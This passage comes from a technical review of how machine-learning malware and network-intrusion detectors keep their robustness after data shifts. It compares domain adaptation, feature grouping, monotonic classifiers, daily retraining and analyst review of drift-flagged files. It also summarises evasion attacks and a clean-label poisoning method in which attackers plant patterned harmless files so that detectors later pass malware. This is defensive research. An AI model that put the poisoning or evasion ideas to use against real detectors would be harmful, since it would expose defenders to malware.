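| Packing and obfuscation | Learned signals | Detection fell from 97.5% to 9.4% (Vieira and colleagues) | Accuracy |
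| New malware family | Learned signals | Detectors trained on other families caught at most 1.2% of Dnotua (Chow and colleagues, 2023) | Accuracy |
| Different collection | Threshold, perhaps margin | Detection fell from 97.5% to 35.5% (Vieira and colleagues) | Accuracy |
| Change within a family | Learned signals and margin | The Airpush detector caught 51% of later Airpush apps (Chow and colleagues, 2023) | Accuracy |
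| Harmless software | Threshold | Almost no change in F1 (Chow and colleagues, 2023) | Accuracy |
| Class balance | None at a fixed threshold | No change in detection or attack success | Follows from the definitions |
| Attackers adapting | Margin | Updates raised accuracy by 30% (Rivas and colleagues) | Accuracy on traffic that includes altered packets |

An ageing detector faces several of these shifts together, so the results for longer time gaps don't belong in a single row.

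Disguised malware and unfamiliar families matter most for accuracy, followed by a change of collection and then change within known families. Changes in harmless software and class balance matter least. The order of the first two is uncertain because the Dnotua figure comes from detectors that were each trained on only one family.

For robustness, the shifts that attackers create probably matter most, because attackers can choose the direction that does the most damage. Packing comes next, since it is a ready-made way to cause such a shift, followed by new families. A new collection and change within families are harder to rank. Changes in harmless software could rank much higher than they do for accuracy, because they affect the threshold. Class balance should stay at the bottom. For behavioural detectors, sandboxes could matter as much as packing, depending on how much malware hides its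 behaviour from sandboxes.

This second ranking is an inference, except for where it places class balance, and *EXE-Bench* gives a reason to be cautious about it. Ponte and colleagues gave each detector two scores from 0 to 1, one for performance on later files and one for how well it kept detecting malware as attackers made larger changes. The network NGramConv had the second-best score on later files, 0.70, but scored only 0.06 under attack. A version of another network that adds random noise to its input scored 0.52 on later files and 0.62 under attack. Coping with new data and resisting attacks are therefore partly separate abilities, and a shift that does little damage to one could do a lot to the other.

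All the attacks in *EXE-Bench* used malware from the training period. Running them on the later files too would show whether attacks succeed more often after a shift. To rank the shifts, researchers would also need to compare a hardened detector with an ordinary one on a separate test set for each shift. The shift that most reduces the hardened detector's advantage would be the most harmful to the defence. One test set could contain a new malware family from the same months as the training data. Another could contain the same programs before and after packing, and a third could contain malware from a different collection. A fourth test could keep the malware the same but use newer harmless files to set the detection threshold.

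## What can restore or preserve robustness after a shift?

An operator can adapt the detector to the new data, build it on features that attackers can't easily change, retrain it continually, or send unfamiliar files to human analysts. Most of the experiments behind these approaches use photographs, a random split of apps, or a few days of network traffic, so they don't test the approaches on a real shift in malware.

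| Approach | What it needs after the shift | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust domain adaptation | Many unlabelled files | An adapted detector already gets most new files right | Its mistakes carry over |
| Features that are hard to change | Nothing for the changes it covers | Attackers are limited to certain edits, mostly additions | Lower clean detection |
| Continual retraining | A steady supply of labels | Labels arrive soon, and attackers don't control the files | Analysts' time and repeated training |
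| Drift detection with review | Analysts' verdicts on flagged files | Evasive malware looks unusual | Analysts' time |

### Adapting without labels

Domain adaptation can make a model more accurate on new data without new labels, and adversarial training can make it more robust. Huang and colleagues found that doing both at once works badly. They used Office-31, which has 4,110 photographs of 31 kinds of object from an online shop, webcams and digital cameras. A network adapted with the CDAN method classified 88.2% of the new images correctly, and 34.7% under attack. Adding ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 59.1% but cut accuracy without an attack to 69.9%.

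Their explanation builds on the conflict from the theory section, where a model can give the same answer before and after an attack and still be wrong. Both answers come from the same network, so training can make them agree by changing either one. If the attack makes the network mistake a mug for a lamp, the network may learn to call the unaltered mug a lamp too, even though domain adaptation is meant to keep that answer correct. Huang and colleagues call this "entanglement".

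They avoid it by using two networks:

1. The first network, the teacher, learns from labelled source images and unlabelled target images in the usual way, with no defence. Training then stops, and its answers no longer change.
2. The second network, the student, trains on target images only. It learns to give the teacher's answer for the clean image on both the clean image and an attacked version. Answers that the teacher is unsure of count for less.

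Because the teacher's answers are fixed, attacked images can't pull them in the wrong direction. (The method is called DART, but it is unrelated to the DART in the earlier image experiments.) The justification is a bound on the student's errors:

$$\text{err}(h;\tilde T)+\text{err}(h;T)\;\le\;\Pr[h(\tilde x)\neq t(x)]+\Pr[h(x)\neq t(x)]+2\,\text{err}(t;T)$$

Here h is the student, t is the teacher, T is the clean target data and $\tilde T$ is the same data under attack. Training the student reduces the first two terms on the right but can't reduce the third, which is twice the teacher's error. The undefended drift-adaptive detector in Li and colleagues' Windows study missed about 30% of new malware. A student that copied it would learn to miss mostly the same files, with or without an attack.

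The table shows accuracy on Office-31, averaged over six pairs of domains. The 40-step attack is a close relative of PGD.

| Training | No attack | 40-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation only | 88.2% | 34.7% | 12.5% |
| With adversarial training | 69.9% | 59.1% | 25.8% |
| With TRADES | 78.8% | 63.9% | 32.8% |
| Teacher and student | 88.0% | 87.4% | 84.9% |

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The student trained on the same target images that the researchers later attacked, whereas an operator needs protection on files that haven't arrived yet. The 40-step attack also seems weak for its size. On one pair of domains, the student was more accurate under attack (94.7%) than without one (94.1%), which can't happen if the attack always finds the most damaging change. On the OfficeHome images, the undefended network still classified 34.5% correctly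 under attack, while Wang and colleagues' undefended network classified only 1.5% correctly on the same dataset under a nominally much smaller attack.

The results were less impressive on DomainNet, a harder test with 345 kinds of object. Averaged over 20 pairs of domains, the student's accuracy was 38.1% on clean images and 18.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 29.7% and 18.8% for an earlier method, SRoUDA. The student was therefore more accurate on clean images but had no advantage under attack. The gain was also smaller on product reviews, the only dataset without images, where accuracy under attack rose from 33.2% with no defence to 48.3% with adversarial training and 58.9% with a student.

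In these experiments, nobody appears to label the target data, which suits malware detection because operators see far more files than they can label. But the unlabelled sample has to contain the new malware. If one file in a hundred is malicious, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 malicious files, spread over many families. Huang and colleagues concede that the method also assumes the defender knows which attack to train against.

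### Grouping features that belong together

Adaptation has to be repeated after every shift, but a detector that reads only features an attacker can't easily change might stay robust without new data. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to guarantee robustness. One is to use only features that are hard to modify, with any classifier. The other is to use features that an attacker can only increase, with a classifier whose score never falls as those features increase.

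Bostani and colleagues tried a looser version of the first idea in the study that warned about traces of app markets. An app that performs some task usually has several features that go together, such as a permission and the system call that uses it. The researchers call these dependencies domain constraints. They measured which features occur together in the training apps and divided the features into groups on that basis. The classifier then reads a single value for each group:

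$$l_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}>\theta\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad s_i=\sum_{j\in A_i} w_j x_j$$

$A_i$ is the group, $x_j$ is 1 if the app has feature j, and $w_j$ is a positive weight for how closely that feature belongs to the group. The threshold θ lies between 0.5 and 1. If every weight is 0.5 and θ is 0.7, one feature from the group gives 0.62, so the group stays at 0. An attacker who adds only that feature therefore does not change the classifier's input. Two features give 0.73, which switches the group to 1.

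Bostani and colleagues call this domain adaptation, with ordinary malware as the source domain and adversarial examples as the target, but it uses no data from after a shift.

They tested the grouping on the DREBIN detector, using the same 170,000 apps as Pierazzi and colleagues. Sec-SVM, an older defence, spreads a linear detector's weight more evenly over its features. The last two columns show the share of altered malware that each detector still caught.

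| Detector | Clean detection rate | False-positive rate | Under PK-Greedy | Under EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DREBIN | 87.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 26.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| DREBIN with grouped features | 77.5% | 1.3% | 13.8% | 87.0% |

Grouping protected well against EvadeDroid, which was limited to ten queries to the detector. It provided little protection against PK-Greedy, which used knowledge of the detector and its groups, though successful evasions then required an average of 86 added features, up from 9. Grouping also lowered clean detection by about ten points.

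The apps in the training and test sets came from the same period, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection lasts. It may not, because the groups come from source data. Bostani and colleagues recommend updating the groups before each retraining, since new malware may combine features differently. The group that counted most towards a harmless verdict contained three Alibaba and Taobao web addresses, three app screens from one software component and a permission. Bostani and colleagues think this group reflects what an app does, but it could equally be a trace of one company's software, in which case it would stop being useful when that software changed.

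### Detectors whose score can't be lowered by additions

A monotonic classifier gives a firmer guarantee. Its score f satisfies

$$x\le x' \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x)\le f(x')$$

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is smaller in x′ than in x. Suppose the detector flags a file x, and an attacker adds content that produces x′. No feature has fallen, so the score hasn't fallen either, and the detector still flags the file.

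This argument holds at any threshold and for any file x, whether it comes from last year's training set or a new malware family. Adversarial training makes a detector resist attacks around its training files, while monotonicity constrains the scoring rule on every input. Attacks that only add features therefore have a success rate of zero on both source and target data. The Android attacks that insert working code from harmless apps only add features, so a monotonic detector based on the presence of features would stop all of them.

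A monotonic classifier also needs features that attackers cannot easily lower. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* notes that attackers find it hard to remove readable strings from a program but can easily lower the proportion of one byte by adding others. A monotonic classifier that used byte proportions would therefore give no protection against added bytes.

The main weakness of monotonic detectors is that attackers can still evade them by lowering or removing features. Rules A and B, the two simple detectors from the theory section, are both monotonic, so nobody can evade either of them by raising a feature. Rule A failed on the newer malware because the attacker was allowed to lower features. Packing can also remove features. Monotonic detectors that monitor behaviour have the same weakness. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva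 and colleagues (2018) built models in which each new line of a program's activity log can only raise the estimated probability that it is malware. Malware can't evade such a model by adding harmless actions, but it can by delaying its harmful actions until the recording ends.

The guarantee covers only files the detector already flags, so detection of unmodified malware can still fall after a shift. A monotonic detector would also miss the Dnotua family if it gave that family's distinguishing features as little weight as Chow and colleagues' Android detector did. If a shift lowers detection from 90% to 40%, attackers can't hide the detected 40% by adding content, but the other 60% evade detection without any changes.

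The restriction can make it harder to tell malware from harmless software even before a shift. An installer and a piece of malware may both write files and arrange to run at startup. The installer's help text and familiar libraries might mark it as harmless, but a monotonic detector can't lower its score for these features, because malware authors could copy them. Its score therefore stays high, and the operator may have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and so miss more malware. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotonicity reduced one early classifier's detection rate over time by 13%.

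Researchers have tried to reduce this drawback in several ways. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* applies a similar rule to malicious files only, so harmless files can score lower when content is added. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) limits how far the score can fall when an attacker changes any of a chosen set of easily changed features. If that limit is 2 points, every file scoring more than 2 points above the threshold will still be detected after such changes. This guarantee also holds on any data, but a shift that lowers malware scores will leave fewer malicious files that far above the threshold.

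*More Is Never Less* (2026) scores the text strings in a program separately and keeps the highest values, so added strings can't dilute the evidence from the others. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one on suitably processed features. So in principle, a monotonic detector can be as accurate as any other robust detector. The paper's ERDALT framework tries to learn the right processing together with the classifier.

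### Retraining every day

Retraining a detector to keep up with drift also makes an attacker's knowledge of it out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) report in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that this effect can be large. They retrained three intrusion detectors daily on a mixture of new and old traffic, with no adversarial training. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector as it was on the first day, and used that knowledge to attack it that day and on each of the next two days. The table gives the detectors' accuracy under PGD, which edited the features directly.

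| Detector | No attack | Attacked on the first day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear SVM | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A single round of retraining undid most of the damage. The proposed explanation is that an attack depends closely on the model's weights, so when the weights change, the alterations no longer push the traffic towards the decision boundary.

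This is evidence about how well attacks made against yesterday's detector transfer to today's. It doesn't show that the retrained detectors were more robust. An attacker who learned the new weights could probably do as much damage as on the first day, but the experiment didn't test this. The SVM's results are also surprisingly good. Its scores under all three attacks on both later days match its unattacked scores to three decimal places, although part of its training data hadn't changed.

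The dataset covers only three days of retraining, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect no such benefit against blind changes, which don't rely on the detector's weights. They also warn about "negative flips", where an update makes the detector vulnerable on an input it previously handled correctly under attack.

### Putting attacks into the updates

Continual adversarial training adds newly altered examples to each update, so the detector learns about new data and new attacks together. The same group has proposed a version for intrusion detectors, called adaptive continuous adversarial training. The contest that Rivas and colleagues simulated gives the clearest figures, because the defending program retrained on both altered packets and new traffic, and the attacking program then adapted to the updated detector.

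On one dataset, an attack lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 64.5% before the defender's updates, and from 91.9% to 78.5% after them. The updates therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points without an attack and raised it by 14 points under attack. Under two other attack algorithms, they raised it by 6 and 13 points.

On the second dataset, by contrast, the updates did not improve the detector's accuracy under attack. Before the updates, the attack lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless traffic, from 97.6% to 68.5%. After the updates, balanced accuracy fell from 86.1% to 68.0%. The drop shrank from 29 points to 18 only because the detector had become worse on unaltered traffic. The other two attack algorithms gave the same result.

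A hardened detector can lose robustness if its updates leave out attacks. McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors became easier to evade after updates that contained only unaltered new malware. Including attacks takes time, though, and each MalGuise update in Li and colleagues' Windows study took 18 hours. The source malware and the attack don't change from month to month, so an operator could reuse the altered copies, but only while the attack stays relevant.

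### Late labels and planted files

Retraining also depends on labels, which often arrive after the harm is done. Rivas and colleagues describe a financial company whose analysts label packets as malicious only after investigating a rise in failed transactions. Suppose labels take two weeks and the operator retrains every four. The newest malware in the detector's training data is then two weeks old just after an update and six weeks old just before the next. A malware family that appears and disappears within this delay is gone before the detector can learn from it.

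Attackers can also try to influence the labelled data. Yang and colleagues studied a form of poisoning in which every label is correct, so checking labels more carefully doesn't help. The attacker adds a particular pattern to harmless programs and uploads them to a public service where defenders collect training files. Analysts label the programs harmless, and the detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker later adds the same pattern to malware so that the detector will classify it as harmless.

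A monotonic detector would resist this attack if its features and the pattern meet the conditions above. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can only increase feature values, and a monotonic detector can't learn to treat an increase as a sign of harmless software. This conclusion follows from the definition of a monotonic detector rather than from an experiment, since Yang and colleagues attacked ordinary neural networks.

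### Sending unusual files to analysts

An operator can also have people examine the files that a drift detector flags as unusual. Yang and colleagues attacked two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, each combined with a malware classifier. CADE compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and measures the distance from that list to the centre of each class. Transcendent checks how unusual a file is compared with training files of the class the classifier chose.

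In most of the experiments, analysts could examine the 500 most unusual files, and they blocked any malware they found. The Windows test month had 6,212 files, so 500 was about 8% of the total. To succeed, altered malware had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the top 500.

With CADE, making larger changes to the malware could reduce the attacker's overall success. Larger changes helped fool the classifier, but they also produced feature values unlike anything in the training data, so the file was flagged for analysts to review. Planting more poisoned files could also reduce the attacker's success, for a similar reason. CADE has to keep different files distinguishable in a small space, and it moved files with the attacker's pattern away from the centre of the harmless class.

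Transcendent was less helpful against large changes. In this setup, it measured how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes, so a file far into the harmless side can look typical even if it resembles no real harmless program. An operator can't assume that all drift detectors make evasion harder by the same amount.

The success rates come from altering malware in the original training set, so they don't show how the combination performs on malware that has changed since then. New malware may look unusual even before an attacker alters it, which would make the attacker's task harder. But if a large shift, such as an operating-system update, makes thousands of harmless programs look unusual too, they can take up some of the 500 review places and leave fewer for malware.

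### With only a few new labels

An operator who can label 50 files a month should first use protections that need no labels, such as monotonic rules for features that attackers can only increase. For labeling, Rivas and colleagues recommend a small random sample of files and report that even 20 can help. Choosing the files the detector was least certain about earned their defending program slightly more reward, but this method can fail when a detector is wrong with high confidence, because few files are then marked as uncertain.

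Using the detector's own predictions as labels did worst in the experiment. The scoring may partly explain this, because it penalised the defender for using more data even when that data needed no manual labelling. The method is still risky after a shift, because a detector that confidently classifies a new malware family as harmless would then be trained on that error.

Random sampling works less well for malware than for the first dataset, in which harmful and harmless traffic were balanced. If 1% of files are malicious, a random sample of 50 files a month will contain, on average, one piece of malware every two months. The operator would do better to take most of the files from those that the drift detector flags or that score just below the threshold, and to pick a smaller number at random to find what both methods miss.

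Each new piece of labelled malware can provide many training examples, because altered copies that still work don't need to be labelled again. The training set should also include some altered harmless files, so that the detector doesn't learn to recognise the alterations instead of the malware.

After each update, the operator needs to check the following on recent files that played no part in training:

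- **False-positive rate.** If 3,000 recent harmless files produce no false alarms, the operator can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.
- **Clean detection rate.** This should use the threshold that meets the false-positive limit on the recent files.
- **Attack success rate.** The attack has to run afresh against the updated detector. Old altered files may fail just because the weights have moved, as in the daily retraining experiment.
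- **The benefit of the defence.** An undefended detector trained on the same files shows how many attacks would have succeeded without it.
- **Negative flips.** These are malware files that the previous version caught under attack and the new one misses. An unchanged average can hide them if other files have improved.

Small samples limit what these checks can detect. If the detector catches 70 recent malware files and an attack hides 14 of them, the attack success rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. The operator could not distinguish a rise to 25% after one update from chance, and would have to combine results from several updates to notice a slow loss of robustness.
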